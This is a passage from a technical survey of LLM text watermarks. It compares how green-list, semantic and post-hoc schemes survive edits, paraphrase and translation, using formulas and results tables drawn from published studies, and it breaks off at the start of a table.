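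| 10% replaced by synonyms | 81.8% | 74.6% | 59.3% |
| 20% replaced by synonyms | 40.7% | 21.4% | 9.9% |
| 20% deleted | 73.0% | 50.7% | 23.7% |
| 20% inserted | 84.5% | 69.7% | 47.5% |
| 20% cut off | 98.4% | 98.9% | 98.8% |

The results agree with the derivation. A wider context makes scattered edits more damaging but has no clear effect on truncation, and replacement does more harm than deletion or insertion. The formula does not account for repeated contexts, which this scheme has to leave unmarked to preserve the model's probabilities. Short contexts repeat more often, so with h = 2 only 86.6% of the tokens carried the mark, compared with 97.2% for h = 4. At 200 tokens, this made no difference to the results for unedited text.

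Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Disclosure Watermarking for Large Language Models*, tested several multi-bit watermarks with a 24-bit message in 200 tokens. They report bit accuracy, the share of the message's bits that the decoder reads correctly. Guessing would give 50%. The more accurate of two single-level versions of their scheme had a bit accuracy of 98.1% on unedited text. The table shows its accuracy after random edits.

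| Share of tokens edited | Replacement | Insertion | Deletion |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5% | 94.9% | 95.2% | 95.8% |
| 10% | 89.8% | 90.6% | 92.0% |
| 20% | 75.2% | 78.2% | 79.8% |

The formula can be checked against their figures for BiMark, an earlier scheme that puts one bit of the message in each token. Replacing 5%, 10% and 20% of the tokens lowered BiMark's bit accuracy from 89.4% to 83.3%, 76.8% and 65.8%. If the evidence for each bit adds up to a roughly normal score, 77%, 59% and 33% of the signal survived. The formula predicts the same percentages for a context width of 4, where it gives (1 − p)^5. The decline therefore has the predicted shape, but the fit alone can't establish which width the experiment used.

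Luan and colleagues replaced 30% of the eligible words, such as nouns and verbs, with synonyms. With enough text and a nominal false positive rate of 1%, the true positive rate stayed above 85% for their own green-list watermark, VOW, and for two versions of the original green list. VOW had a context width of 2 in this comparison. It kept more of its signal with a width of 1 and less with a width of 4.

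If 30% of all tokens had changed, the formula would predict a worse result. With h = 2, the score of a text that started at z = 6.5 would fall to 2.2, and the detector would find slightly under half of such texts. But if half of the words were eligible, only about 15% of the tokens changed, so the average score would be 4.0 and the detection rate about 95%.

The kind of edit matters as well as the number. Liang and colleagues had Qwen2.5-14B, an open model, write conclusions for academic papers, and measured these true positive rates at a false positive rate of 1%:

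| Edit | Green list with context | Fixed green list | SynthID-Text | Gumbel-max |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 99.3% | 99.3% | 99.8% | 99.6% |
| Synonyms | 88.7% | 97.6% | 91.9% | 98.6% |
| Misspellings | 91.5% | 73.8% | 92.8% | 99.6% |
| Typing errors | 22.2% | 93.0% | 32.1% | 95.6% |
| Swapped words | 42.9% | 92.9% | 41.5% | 98.2% |

A typing error can split a word into several unfamiliar tokens, so it may disturb much more of the text than a synonym does. The fixed list was far more robust to typing errors and swapped words, as expected from the derivation, but its poor result on misspellings does not fit the derivation. This may be because a fixed list gives a common word the same colour everywhere, so misspelling that word throughout a text changes many tokens in the same direction.

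The Gumbel-max watermark did best on all four edits even though it also depends on context. Liang and colleagues attribute the robustness of such schemes to a stronger signal in each token. However, Gumbel-max text scored lower on their measures of quality. A detector that gave more weight to high-entropy tokens raised the detection rate for the green list with context from 22.2% to 47.2% after typing errors and from 42.9% to 65.0% after swaps.

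### Text that starts with a weaker mark

The formula gives the share of the evidence that survives editing, so a text that starts with more evidence can withstand more edits. With h = 1, replacing 22% of the tokens in the 200-token example lowers its average score to the threshold of 4. A 100-token text with the same share of green tokens starts at 4.6 and falls to 4 after 7% of its tokens are replaced. A 50-token text starts at 3.2, which is below the threshold before any edits.

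The low entropy of factual writing and code has a similar effect. If half of the tokens in the 200-token example had no plausible alternative, and the rest were as before, the surplus would fall from 40 to 20 and z to about 3.3, even without editing.

In *Robust Detection of Watermarks for Large Language Models Under Human Edits*, Li, Ruan and colleagues (2024) tested a watermark that was weak even before editing. They used the Gumbel-max watermark on OPT-1.3B, at a setting that favours the most likely tokens. At a false positive rate of 1%, the detector found 87.8% of unedited 400-token texts, but only 64.7% after they replaced a random 5% of the tokens with synonyms. If the scores are roughly normal, the average score fell from about 3.5 to 2.7. That is a 23% loss from changing one token in twenty, so each edit must have disturbed several tokens. When they instead replaced the 5% of tokens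 with the strongest signal, which an ordinary editor could not identify without the key, the detection rate dropped to 30.2%.

Li and colleagues recover some of the loss with a different test. The usual detector adds up all the token scores, so noise from edited and forced tokens can hide the few that still carry the mark. Their test instead checks whether any part of the score distribution differs too much from what unmarked text would produce. They prove that it can detect marks too sparse for any test based on a sum. In their experiments, it helped more when the edits affected the strongest tokens than when the edits were random.

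However, a detector cannot recover evidence that the unedited text never contained. *Can we Watermark Low-Entropy LLM Outputs?* (2026) describes a watermark that could in theory survive random substitution of almost half the tokens, but its guarantee still requires a minimum of entropy in the output. *Watermarking Diffusion Language Models* (2025) reports strong detection in 300-token texts until about 30% of the words had been deleted or replaced. The test used a context width of 1 and δ = 4, twice the usual strength. None of these experiments reports how often a detector finds the watermark in edited code.

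### The same edits and log search

Nobody seems to have published a test of log search after light edits of this kind, but the overlap formula of Krishna and colleagues gives a rough estimate of their effect. Replacing a fifth of the words lowers the score from 1 to about 0.80, deleting a fifth lowers it to 0.89, and inserting a fifth lowers it to 0.91. Swapping the positions of words doesn't change the score, and a misspelling affects only the match for that word. Since log search worked well on question answers that had been paraphrased much more heavily, light edits to a complete output should rarely prevent it from being found.

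Truncation hurts log search more than it hurts the watermark. When Krishna and colleagues indexed only whole outputs and searched for unaltered halves of them, log search missed about one in seven. The watermark in the 200-token example would still score 4.6 after losing half its text, enough to detect about 99% of such texts at the same 1% false positive rate.

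## Which watermarks remain detectable after paraphrase?

In recent tests, a single rewrite by a language model left most watermarks undetectable in most texts of a few hundred words. Designers have responded by tying the watermark to a text's meaning, which a good paraphrase keeps. These semantic watermarks have beaten the original green list in some tests, but the fixed green list has beaten most of them where researchers reported results for both. The main exception is PostMark, which did better than the fixed list on models trained to follow instructions. It does this by rewriting the model's answer to add words.

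### Tying the mark to meaning

Paraphrasing, like lighter editing, replaces marked tokens and changes the contexts from which the detector rebuilds the green lists. SIR, a scheme by Aiwei Liu and colleagues, is designed to keep the lists recoverable. An embedding model turns the preceding text into a vector representing its meaning, and a small neural network turns this vector into a value for every token in the vocabulary, usually close to 1 or −1. The software raises the logits of tokens with positive values, which act as the green list, and lowers the rest.

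The network has to give similar texts similar lists. Li, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *DualGuard*, follow the same principle and train their network to minimise, over pairs of texts i and j,

|φ(cos(e_i, e_j)) − cos(Θ(e_i), Θ(e_j))|, with φ(x) = tanh(τ(x − x̄)).

Here e_i is the embedding of text i, and Θ(e_i) is the set of values that the network computes from it. The average similarity between training texts is x̄, and τ sets how steeply φ rises. Training pushes two contexts' lists to agree if the contexts are more alike than average, and pushes the lists apart if the contexts are less alike. Other terms in the training formula make the network favour about as many tokens as it disfavours, and stop it from favouring the same tokens in every text.

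A token that the paraphraser replaced is green only by chance, even if the detector recovers the right green list. The same is true with a fixed green list, and its detector doesn't need to recover the list. At equal strength, SIR can therefore at best match the fixed list after a paraphrase. SIR's advantage is that its list changes with the subject, which makes it harder for an outsider to learn.

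Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *SemStamp*, mark whole sentences instead of tokens. Their method has four steps.

1. Draw d random planes through the space of sentence embeddings. A sentence lies on one side or the other of each plane, which gives it a signature of d bits. With d = 3 the planes cut the space into eight regions.
2. Use the signature of the previous sentence as the seed for a random choice of valid regions. With γ = 0.25, two of the eight are valid.
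3. Let the model write a candidate for the next sentence. Keep it if it falls in a valid region and not too close to a plane. Otherwise let the model try again, up to a set limit.
4. To test a text, count the sentences that fall in valid regions and compute the same z-score as for green tokens.

The rule about distance from the planes makes a small shift in meaning less likely to change the signature. For the same reason, Hou and colleagues trained the embedding model to place a sentence close to its paraphrase. The method takes a lot of computation because the language model has to write about four candidates per sentence if they spread evenly over the regions, and more once the distance rule applies.

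A short text also gives the detector few sentences to test. If all ten sentences in a text are valid, z is 5.5. An unmarked ten-sentence text has six or more valid sentences about 2% of the time and seven or more about 0.35% of the time, so a false positive rate of 1% requires a threshold of seven. Suppose a paraphrase leaves each signature unchanged 80% of the time. A sentence is sure to stay valid only if its own signature and the previous one are both unchanged, which happens 64% of the time. The other sentences are valid about a quarter of the time, so an average of 7.3 of the ten remain valid, barely above the threshold.

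Random planes can also separate sentences that mean nearly the same thing. *k-SemStamp* (2024) replaces the planes with clusters of similar sentences from the kind of text the model will write, and reports better robustness and fewer rejected candidates. Both versions still depend on sentence order, which makes them fragile when a paraphraser reorders, splits or merges sentences, as *SAMark* (2026) points out.

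*PostMark* (Chang, Krishna and colleagues, 2024) adds its watermark after the model has finished writing. It uses a secret table that pairs each word of a vocabulary with the embedding of a randomly chosen document. The vocabulary leaves out names, rare words and function words such as "the". To mark a text, the software computes the text's embedding, finds the words whose secret embeddings are closest to it, and drops those that have little to do with the subject. A second language model, GPT-4o in the main experiments, then rewrites the text to include the remaining words. These amount to 12% of the text's length, or 24 words for a 200-word answer.

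The detector computes the embedding of the suspect text, draws up a word list in the same way, and calculates

p = (listed words present in the text) / (all listed words).

A listed word counts as present if the text contains it or a close synonym, so rewording affects the test less. The method also needs no access to the model's probabilities, so a company that only buys a model's output can use it. But someone has to run a second model over every answer and accept its changes.

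### What the tests found

Three other recent schemes were also tested against paraphrase, though they have different aims. VOW, by Luan and colleagues, is a green-list watermark that lets an organisation check a document without showing it to the provider. The mixture-of-experts watermark by te Lintelo and colleagues is for providers whose model has been stolen. DualGuard, by Li and colleagues, is meant to recognise harmful passages added to watermarked text.

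The table gives detection rates after one paraphrase, along with initial rates and text lengths where known. The last column lists which of three simple baselines the same paper tested: log search, a passive detector or the fixed green list. Chang and colleagues took their figures for SIR and k-SemStamp from an earlier publication.

| Scheme | Tested by | Model and texts | Rewriter | Tokens | False positives | Before | After | Simple baselines |
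| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SIR | Chang and colleagues | OPT-1.3B, news | GPT-3.5 | – | 1% | 99.4% | 24.7% | Fixed list |
| SIR | Liang and colleagues | Qwen2.5-14B, paper conclusions | DIPPER | – | 1% | 97.8% | 30.0% | Fixed list, passive detector |
| SemStamp | Hou and colleagues | OPT-1.3B, news | GPT-3.5 | 200 | 1% | 93.9% | 33.9% | Fixed list |
| k-SemStamp | Chang and colleagues | OPT-1.3B, news | GPT-3.5 | – | 1% | 98.1% | 55.5% | Fixed list |
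| PostMark | Chang and colleagues | OPT-1.3B, news | GPT-3.5 | – | 1% | 98.2% | 67.2% | Fixed list |
| PostMark | Chang and colleagues | GPT-4, questions | GPT-3.5 | – | 1% | 99.4% | 65.0% | Fixed list, on other models |
| DualGuard | Li and colleagues | OPT-1.3B, news | Machine paraphrase | – | 5% | – | 86.0% | None |
| SynthID-Text | Li and colleagues | OPT-1.3B, news | Machine paraphrase | – | 5% | – | 20.5% | None |
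| VOW | Luan and colleagues | Qwen2.5-3B, questions | GPT-3.5; GPT-5.6 Luna | about 500–1,000 | 1% | over 99% | under 10% | None |
| Mixture-of-experts | te Lintelo and colleagues | OLMoE, mixed | Qwen2.5-7B | 300 | 1% | 95.3% | 34.9% | None |
| Mixture-of-experts | te Lintelo and colleagues | DeepSeek-V2-Lite, mixed | Qwen2.5-7B | 300 | 1% | 91.6% | 57.0% | None |

VOW's results are the worst in the table, and they come from the most recent rewriter, GPT-5.6 Luna. Luan and colleagues also ran the test with GPT-3.5, and with either rewriter VOW detected fewer than one text in ten at every context width they tried. The paraphrases were slightly longer than the originals, so shortening can't explain the low detection rates. The remaining signal was clearest with a context width of 1 and almost gone with 4, as the reasoning about edits predicts. They did not test a width of zero, the fixed list.

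The test texts may have been unusually hard to mark. The model had to answer questions in very simple language and short sentences, as if for a five-year-old, which leaves fewer suitable words at each position. Simple language also repeats itself, and VOW's detector counts each combination of context and token only once, so repeats add no evidence. The results are still a warning for other schemes, because the two versions of the original green-list watermark in the same test did not remain reliably detectable either.

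The mixture-of-experts watermark has less evidence to lose. Te Lintelo and colleagues train three small parts of the model, its experts, to favour a fixed green list, and the mark can enter only where the model sends a token through one of them. In OLMoE this happens at about 37% of positions, or roughly 110 in a text of 300 tokens. The detector runs the text through the marked model to find these positions, and then computes

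Z = (H − Σ μ_t) / √(Σ μ_t(1 − μ_t)),

where H is the number of green tokens at those positions and μ_t is the total probability that the unmarked model gives to green tokens at position t. Subtracting the expected count corrects the plain fixed list's bias from common words that happen to be green. A paraphrase replaces green tokens and also changes the model's path through its experts, so the detector looks for some of the evidence in the wrong places.

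The more changes a watermark survives, the more easily someone can insert a harmful passage into marked text and have the detector still attribute the whole text to the provider's model. To detect this tampering, DualGuard, by Li and colleagues, uses a network that produces two sets of token preferences, which agree on harmless text and diverge on harmful text. In their test, DualGuard recognised such tampering with an AUC of 0.93, while the original green list scored 0.51, close to guessing.

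DualGuard did not improve on the original green list at detecting paraphrased text. At a 5% false positive rate, the green list detected 91.5% of the paraphrased news texts, compared with 86.0% for DualGuard and 60.5% for SIR.

SynthID-Text did much worse, with 20.5% on news and 19.5% on book summaries. Its four-token context is a likely cause. In the earlier example of a paraphrase that keeps 60% of the words, only about 8% of the five-token sequences the detector relies on would survive, compared with 36% of neighbouring pairs.

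### Do newer schemes beat the plainest ones?

Chang and colleagues give the most useful comparison, because they included the fixed list and tuned all their baselines to withstand paraphrase. For each of four watermarks, the table shows how many texts were detected after GPT-3.5 rewrote them sentence by sentence, at a false positive rate of 1%. Each figure comes from 500 texts, and the second column gives the average entropy per token.

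| Model and texts | Entropy (bits) | PostMark | Fixed green list | Green list with context | Gumbel-max |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3-8B, continuations | 3.6 | 63.5% | 93.4% | 74.8% | 36.6% |
| Llama-3-8B, questions | 3.5 | 72.5% | 79.6% | 25.6% | 12.4% |
| OPT-1.3B, news | 3.6 | 67.2% | 77.2% | 40.8% | 80.7% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct, continuations | 1.6 | 46.4% | 41.4% | 21.6% | 4.8% |
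| Llama-3-8B-Instruct, questions | 1.3 | 65.7% | 31.8% | 19.0% | 0.6% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct, continuations | 1.4 | 69.2% | 56.0% | 16.0% | 5.0% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct, questions | 1.1 | 56.4% | 41.2% | 23.6% | 0.8% |

The fixed list beat PostMark on all three sets of high-entropy text, and PostMark won on all four sets from models trained to follow instructions. Its smallest lead, five points, could be due to chance with samples of this size, but the other three leads are too large for that. The instruction-trained models are more like the chatbots people use, so PostMark's wins matter more in practice than its losses.

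PostMark does not depend on the entropy of the original model, because its second model can insert a word such as "harbour" even where the first model would almost never have written it. A green list can't do this. In GPT-4's texts, PostMark still detected the watermark in 59.4% of continuations and 65.0% of answers after paraphrase. When open models replaced OpenAI's for both embedding and rewriting, it detected the watermark in 52.1% of continuations.

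This freedom also changes the answer more than a watermark usually does. The marked texts tend to be longer, and Chang and colleagues found that every relatively robust watermark they examined, including their own, made the texts less accurate. The fixed list and the Gumbel-max watermark also caused a lot of repetition. Because the comparison does not hold the loss of quality equal, it shows which settings remain detectable after paraphrase, but not which method is most detectable for a given loss.

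The semantic schemes other than PostMark can be compared only on the news texts in the third row. After paraphrase, SIR detected 24.7% of them, SemStamp 33.9% and k-SemStamp 55.5%, all below the fixed list's 77.2%. SemStamp also did worse than the original green list, though it had done better in its own paper, where Hou and colleagues measured 17.4% for the green list on the same kind of text, compared with 40.8% in the later test. Tuning the green list to withstand paraphrase probably accounts for much of the difference.

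Liang and colleagues tested existing schemes under common conditions on their WaterPark platform and rejected the earlier claim that the fixed list is fragile. Zhao and colleagues had already argued that it was not fragile, based on their own tests with three paraphrasers. After DIPPER rewrote watermarked conclusions of academic papers at a moderate setting, 87.7% of those using the fixed list were detected, compared with 48.5% of those using the green list with context.

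Other claims failed or held only in part. UPV was supposed to remain more detectable than the original green list after rewriting, but its neural-network detector identified only 8.0% of the same texts. An "unbiased" watermark, which preserves the model's probabilities on average, was supposed to withstand word substitution better than the green list. Liang and colleagues found the two about equal against synonym substitution, but the unbiased watermark was much weaker after a paraphrase, with 10.3% detected. Kuditipudi and colleagues' method, which aligns a text with a secret sequence, resisted small edits, but its advantage shrank when the edits changed the text's length.

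Another experiment varied the strength of the paraphrase. In the column headings, the first number is DIPPER's setting for changing the wording, and the second, where there is one, is its setting for reordering the content.

| Scheme | 20 | 40 | 60 | 60 and 20 | 60 and 40 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fixed green list | 94.0% | 91.6% | 84.8% | 84.6% | 78.9% |
| Green list with context | 95.2% | 85.8% | 55.0% | 40.6% | 54.6% |
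| Gumbel-max | 97.1% | 84.7% | 50.0% | 37.8% | 46.0% |
| Secret sequence | 98.8% | 96.2% | 84.0% | 68.6% | 71.4% |
| SIR | 90.2% | 81.4% | 5.0% | 6.7% | 5.1% |

The schemes perform about equally under the lightest paraphrase, so a designer who tested only that setting could report that SIR works well. At the heavier settings SIR fails almost completely, while the fixed list is still detectable in about four texts in five. The figures are not precise. Three of the schemes seem to do better when DIPPER reorders more of the text, which is probably noise. SIR also scores 81.4% at the setting of 40 but only 30.0% in the main experiment at what appears to be the same setting, presumably because the models and texts differ.

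Even the fixed list failed against ChatGPT, a stronger paraphraser. For each scheme, Liang and colleagues took 100 texts that the detector had recognised and had ChatGPT paraphrase each one once. Detection rates fell below 30% for every scheme. After a few more rounds of paraphrasing, the rates for the fixed list and the Gumbel-max watermark were below 15%.

The simpler methods can also be the better choice when a company adds a watermark by paraphrasing. Fernandez, Sander and colleagues (2025), in *How Good is Post-Hoc Watermarking With Language Model Rephrasing?*, studied marking an existing text, such as a copyrighted book, by having a language model rewrite it with a watermark. They used 100 passages of about 200 tokens from Charles Dickens novels and a 3-billion-parameter Llama model. They ran each scheme at several strengths with a context width of 2, and compared the median p-value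 with how natural the rewritten text was, given the original.

Under nucleus sampling, which draws each token only from the most likely candidates, Gumbel-max gave the best trade-off between detection and quality. SynthID-Text and MorphMark, a recent variant of the green list, came next. In Google DeepMind's own comparison, however, SynthID-Text had a small lead over Gumbel-max. The ranking also depends on how the model's tokens are chosen. Most of the other schemes improved considerably with beam search, in which the software develops several versions of a text side by side and keeps the best. Gumbel-max can't use beam search, because the key fixes its choice at every step.

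Gumbel-max was also the best scheme for code, but no scheme did well there. With an 8-billion-parameter Llama model at temperature 1, which leaves the model's probabilities unchanged, the Gumbel-max detector caught 3% of the working programs at a false positive rate of 0.1%. Raising the temperature to 1.4, which makes unlikely tokens more common, increased this to 29%, but then only 71% of the programs still worked. Fernandez and colleagues measured how strongly each method marks a text, but did not paraphrase the marked texts again. Their results show that newer schemes don't necessarily put more evidence into a text than Gumbel-max does, but they don't show which mark would survive a later rewrite.

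### Why the figures disagree

Detection rates for the same watermark can vary widely between papers. Chang and colleagues detected the fixed-list watermark in 93.4% of Llama-3-8B's texts after GPT-3.5 had rewritten them, while Liang and colleagues detected it in under 30% of texts after ChatGPT had rewritten them. Chang and colleagues had GPT-3.5 rewrite each text one sentence at a time, which keeps the sentences in order and probably keeps more of the wording. They had also tuned the watermark to survive paraphrase.

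Hou and colleagues' results show how much depends on the rewriter alone. They used the same news texts and the same settings throughout, with a false positive rate of 1%:

| Rewriter | Green list with context | SemStamp |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 98.4% | 93.9% |
| A small paraphrase model | 82.1% | 83.7% |
| Another small paraphrase model | 31.5% | 56.2% |
| GPT-3.5 | 17.4% | 33.9% |
| GPT-3.5, keeping few word pairs | 5.9% | 31.3% |

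The last row shows results for paraphrases chosen to share as few neighbouring word pairs with the original as possible. The green list lost two thirds of its remaining detections on these and SemStamp lost very few, which is good evidence that SemStamp's mark lies in the sentences and not in the words. SemStamp's lead was larger on book summaries, where its detection rate after the ordinary GPT-3.5 paraphrase was 55.0%, compared with 17.2% for the green list.

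The model that writes the original text matters about as much. In Chang and colleagues' test, the fixed list's detection rate on continuations fell from 93.4% to 41.4% when they replaced Llama-3-8B with its instruction-trained version. Many papers use OPT-1.3B, whose entropy in these tests was 3.6 bits per token, while the instruction-trained models had 1.1 to 1.6. Fernandez and colleagues saw the same effect when they varied the temperature of an 8-billion-parameter model rewriting Wikipedia articles. The median p-value was about 10⁻⁸ at a temperature of 1.2 but 0.015 at 0.8, so a typical text at the lower temperature would not pass a 1% threshold even before paraphrasing.

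Text length affects detection less than the z-score might suggest, at least when little of the watermark remains, because more text helps only if the paraphrase leaves a steady surplus of green tokens. Te Lintelo and colleagues' detector found the watermark in about half of unedited texts at 100 tokens and over 90% at 300, so their detection rates after paraphrase would surely be lower for short texts. Yet VOW's detection rate after paraphrase stayed below 10% on much longer texts.

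The choice of measure can hide most of the detection lost to paraphrasing. Luan and colleagues measured an AUC below 0.8 for the green-list watermark after a GPT-3.5 paraphrase, and point out that its inventors had reported above 0.85 at 200 tokens and above 0.9 at 600. The newer test used the same watermark strength and green-list size but a different model and different questions, and GPT-3.5 may have changed in the meantime. By the conversion used earlier, AUCs of 0.8, 0.85 and 0.9 correspond to true positive rates of only about 13%, 20% and 30% at 1% false positives. The two papers' results therefore differ much less in practical detection than their summaries suggest.

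Similar AUCs can also hide a real advantage. After GPT-3.5 paraphrased the news texts, SemStamp had an AUC of 83.3% and the green list 82.8%, but SemStamp detected nearly twice as many watermarked texts at a 1% false positive rate. SemStamp's scores may vary more because each text has so few sentences. Some paraphrases would then keep nearly all the signatures, while others would lose most of them.

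Allowing more false positives raises every scheme's detection rate. In Hou and colleagues' test, raising the false positive rate from 1% to 5% increased detection of the green list from 17.4% to 46.7%. Li and colleagues report 91.5% for the green list at the same 5% rate, with the same small model and also on news. Their paraphrases, text lengths or settings must therefore have made the watermark much easier to detect, so DualGuard's 86.0% can't be compared directly with SemStamp's 33.9%.

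Results for the Gumbel-max watermark differ even more. On news texts generated by OPT-1.3B, Chang and colleagues detected 80.7% of paraphrased texts at a 1% false positive rate, while Li and colleagues detected 7.0% at a 5% rate. A difference in context width may explain the gap. A watermark with a narrow context survives rewording better but makes the model repeat itself more, and Chang and colleagues saw heavy repetition.

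### Which comparisons are missing?

After paraphrase, PostMark was easier to detect than the fixed list on Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct, which is the clearest evidence that a newer scheme can beat a plain watermark. SemStamp also clearly beat the original green list, but only at the green list's default settings. SIR did worse than the fixed list in both comparisons that included them, and DualGuard did worse than the original green list.

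No published test seems to compare any of these semantic watermarks with log search. PostMark was compared with eight baselines, all of them watermarks, which is surprising because one of its authors, Kalpesh Krishna, proposed log search. PostMark's question-answering test uses the same collection of questions as the 2023 log search experiments. A word search in the 2023 experiments found at least 94% of the answers after a strong paraphrase, while PostMark found between 56% and 73% of its own answers in its test. The models and rewriters differ, and the 2023 logs were small, but PostMark would need a much better result to beat log search on this task.

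Log search can't be used as a baseline for the mixture-of-experts watermark, because a thief runs the stolen model on private machines, where the provider can't see or store the outputs. The natural comparison would be with other watermarks built into a model's weights. Te Lintelo and colleagues tested two such methods on unedited text and after further training of the model, but give no results for them after paraphrase.

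Most of these papers also omit passive detectors. Liang and colleagues included a trained classifier, but its human-like examples came from ChatGPT. A current commercial detector might well flag a GPT-3.5 or GPT-5.6 Luna paraphrase as machine-written, though it couldn't identify whose model wrote the original.

SemStamp and PostMark are also untested against whole-document rewriting, since both papers used paraphrasers that worked sentence by sentence. A chatbot asked to rewrite an essay will often merge sentences and reorder points. This should hurt SemStamp more, because its detector relies on each sentence following the same one as before. PostMark may hold up better because its word list comes from the whole text and does not depend on order.

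The models that wrote the texts are old as well. GPT-4 is the most capable of them, and only PostMark used it. For all the schemes here, including the fixed list, it is unknown how much of the mark would survive if a current frontier model's output were paraphrased.

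## Which watermarks remain detectable after translation?

A detector can often still find a strong watermark in about 200 tokens of text that has been translated into another language and back. If the text stays in the new language, the watermark nearly disappears, and the best remedy so far is to translate the text back before testing it. If the translator is a watermarking model, the translation carries that model's watermark, no matter who wrote the original.

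### Text that stays in the new language

When someone translates a watermarked English text into French, the detector computes its green lists from the French context and checks tokens that the translator chose. Each token is green with probability γ, as in unmarked text. A paraphrase usually leaves a small surplus of green tokens, but a translation leaves almost none, so a longer text is hardly easier to detect. Only tokens that stay the same in both languages, such as names and numbers, can preserve the watermark, and unless the green list is fixed, the tokens before them must stay the same too.

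*Can Watermarks Survive Translation?* (He, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) measured how well three watermarks survive translation: the green list with a context width of 4, an unbiased watermark, and SIR, which derives its green lists from the meaning of the preceding text. Two 7-billion-parameter models, Baichuan and Llama 2, each wrote 200-token answers to 500 English prompts, and a chatbot translated the answers into Chinese, Japanese, French and German. On average, translation changed the watermark scores by 84% to 98%, where a fall to zero would count as 100%. The correlation between a text's scores before and after translation was only 0.05 to 0.28, so a strongly marked text seldom became a strongly marked translation. The watermarks survived no better in French and German than in Chinese and Japanese, although French and German are much closer to English.

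The same thing happens in the other direction. When Baichuan's Chinese answers were translated into English, the AUC was 0.61 for the green list, 0.54 for the unbiased watermark and 0.67 for SIR.

He and colleagues then designed X-SIR to make the watermark survive translation. Suppose the model writes "grey" because it is on the green list, and the translator writes "gris". For "gris" to count as green, the two words must have the same colour, and the French context must produce the same green list as the English one. SIR roughly meets the second condition if its embedding model is multilingual, since a sentence and its translation then get similar vectors. X-SIR adds the first by linking any two tokens that a bilingual dictionary lists as translations of each other and giving every connected group a single colour.

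The grouping leaves fewer word choices that can carry the watermark. If "big" and "large" both translate as "grand", they end up in one group, and choosing between them adds nothing to the watermark. But a paraphraser who swaps them doesn't weaken it either. Zhiwei He and colleagues found X-SIR about as detectable as SIR in unedited text and slightly more detectable after a paraphrase.

X-SIR was much more detectable than SIR after translation. In tests on Baichuan with Chinese and Japanese, it raised the true positive rate by an average of 45 percentage points and the AUC by 0.22. The benefit was much smaller for French and German, which Baichuan's vocabulary covers less well. X-SIR's dictionary contains only whole words, so it can't group the fragments that a tokenizer (the program that cuts text into tokens) makes from words missing from the vocabulary.

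### Languages with little training data

In *Is Multilingual LLM Watermarking Truly Multilingual?*, Mohamed and Gubri (2025) extended X-SIR's dictionary to 17 languages and built a version of the ordinary green-list watermark that assigns tokens to the list in groups. They generated English texts with Aya-23-8B, a multilingual model, and translated them into each language. The table gives averages, with true positive rates measured at a 1% false positive rate.

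| Languages | X-SIR: AUC | X-SIR: detected | Grouped green list: AUC | Grouped green list: detected |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| French, German, Italian, Spanish, Portuguese | 0.786 | 15.8% | 0.792 | 31.1% |
| Polish, Dutch, Russian, Hindi, Korean, Japanese | 0.721 | 12.6% | 0.753 | 26.0% |
| Bengali, Persian, Vietnamese, Hebrew, Ukrainian, Tamil | 0.689 | 10.9% | 0.739 | 22.4% |

Even in the best-supported languages, both schemes missed more than two thirds of the texts. X-SIR's worst result was for Tamil, where it detected 4.9% of the texts, with an AUC of 0.560.

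Mohamed and Gubri trace the decline to the tokenizer. A tokenizer keeps words whole in the languages that dominate its training data and breaks words in other languages into pieces. In Hebrew, an extreme case, only 0.13% of the dictionary's words are single tokens, so almost no words can be grouped. Across three models, detection was better in languages with more whole-word tokens. The amount of training data is only a rough guide to this. X-SIR did better in Vietnamese, which is in the bottom row, than in Japanese or Hindi.

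Another experiment raises doubts about how much the grouping contributes. It removed one language at a time from X-SIR's dictionary and tested detection on translations into that language. The average AUC fell by 0.025 on one model and rose by 0.009 on another, although it should have dropped sharply if the groups carried the watermark through translation. Part of what X-SIR detects may therefore come from the multilingual embedding or from names and numbers, and its large gains on Baichuan may depend on that model's unusually good coverage of Chinese and Japanese.

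### Translating the text back before testing it

Mohamed and Gubri propose to leave the watermark alone and change the detector. Their method, STEAM, works on a suspect text as follows.

1. Translate the text into a candidate language, chosen from 133.
2. Run the ordinary watermark detector on the result and record its z-score.
3. Use the scores so far, and the grammatical and phonological similarity of the languages, to choose the next candidate.
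4. Stop after at most 20 candidates and report the highest score.

If a model wrote the text in English and someone translated it into Bengali, translating it back into English should give the highest score, because this restores many of the original tokens. The search across languages is needed only because the original language is unknown. The method works with any watermark, and new languages can be added later, since the provider doesn't have to change how the model writes.

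Taking the highest of 20 scores also raises the scores of human text. If the scores were independent, the threshold for a 1% false positive rate would rise from z = 2.3 to about 3.3. A provider whose model writes mostly in a few languages could test only those languages and keep the threshold lower.

Mohamed and Gubri report that STEAM found on average 37.4 percentage points more texts than the grouping schemes at a fixed false positive rate of 1%, and that it raised the AUC by 0.23. Added to the rates in the table, that gain would mean STEAM detects roughly half to two thirds of texts. They say that a low-quality translator is enough for languages with little training data. *Evaluating the Robustness and Accuracy of Text Watermarking Under Real-World Cross-Lingual Manipulations* (2025) likewise found that X-SIR itself survives better when a text is translated back into the language in which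 the model wrote it.

A detector that translates text back into its original language can use only what remains of the watermark after both translations, so the round-trip results below also indicate how well this approach can work.

### What a round trip leaves

*ChainMark* (2026) measured how much watermark score was lost over 1,200 round-trip translations. Three models wrote 300 texts of 200 tokens in four subject areas, and an open translation model translated each text into French, German, Russian and Chinese, and back from each. When a round trip changed a share p of the tokens, the watermark kept at least about (1 − p)² of its score, which matches the formula for scattered replacements with a context width of 1. A round trip therefore did no more harm than random edits to the same number of tokens, and the score halved when about 29% of the tokens changed.

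The trouble is that translation changes a lot of tokens. In a further test through Chinese, a variant of the watermark kept only 23% to 27% of its score, which by the same rule means that about half the tokens or more had changed. The variant could afford this because its mark was so strong. It sorts the vocabulary into five groups and allows only two of them to follow any given group, so 40% of neighbouring pairs fit the pattern by chance. In marked text at least 88% did. For 200 tokens that gives

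z = (0.88 − 0.40) / √(0.40 × 0.60 / 200) ≈ 13.9,

and a quarter of this, about 3.5, is still above the 2.3 that a 1% false positive rate requires. The green-list example used earlier started at 6.5 and would end at about 1.6.

Li and colleagues' tests of DualGuard included translation into Chinese and back. OPT-1.3B generated news texts of about 200 tokens, and GPT-4.1 translated them in both directions.

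| Watermark | AUC | Detected at 5% false positives |
| --- | --- | --- |
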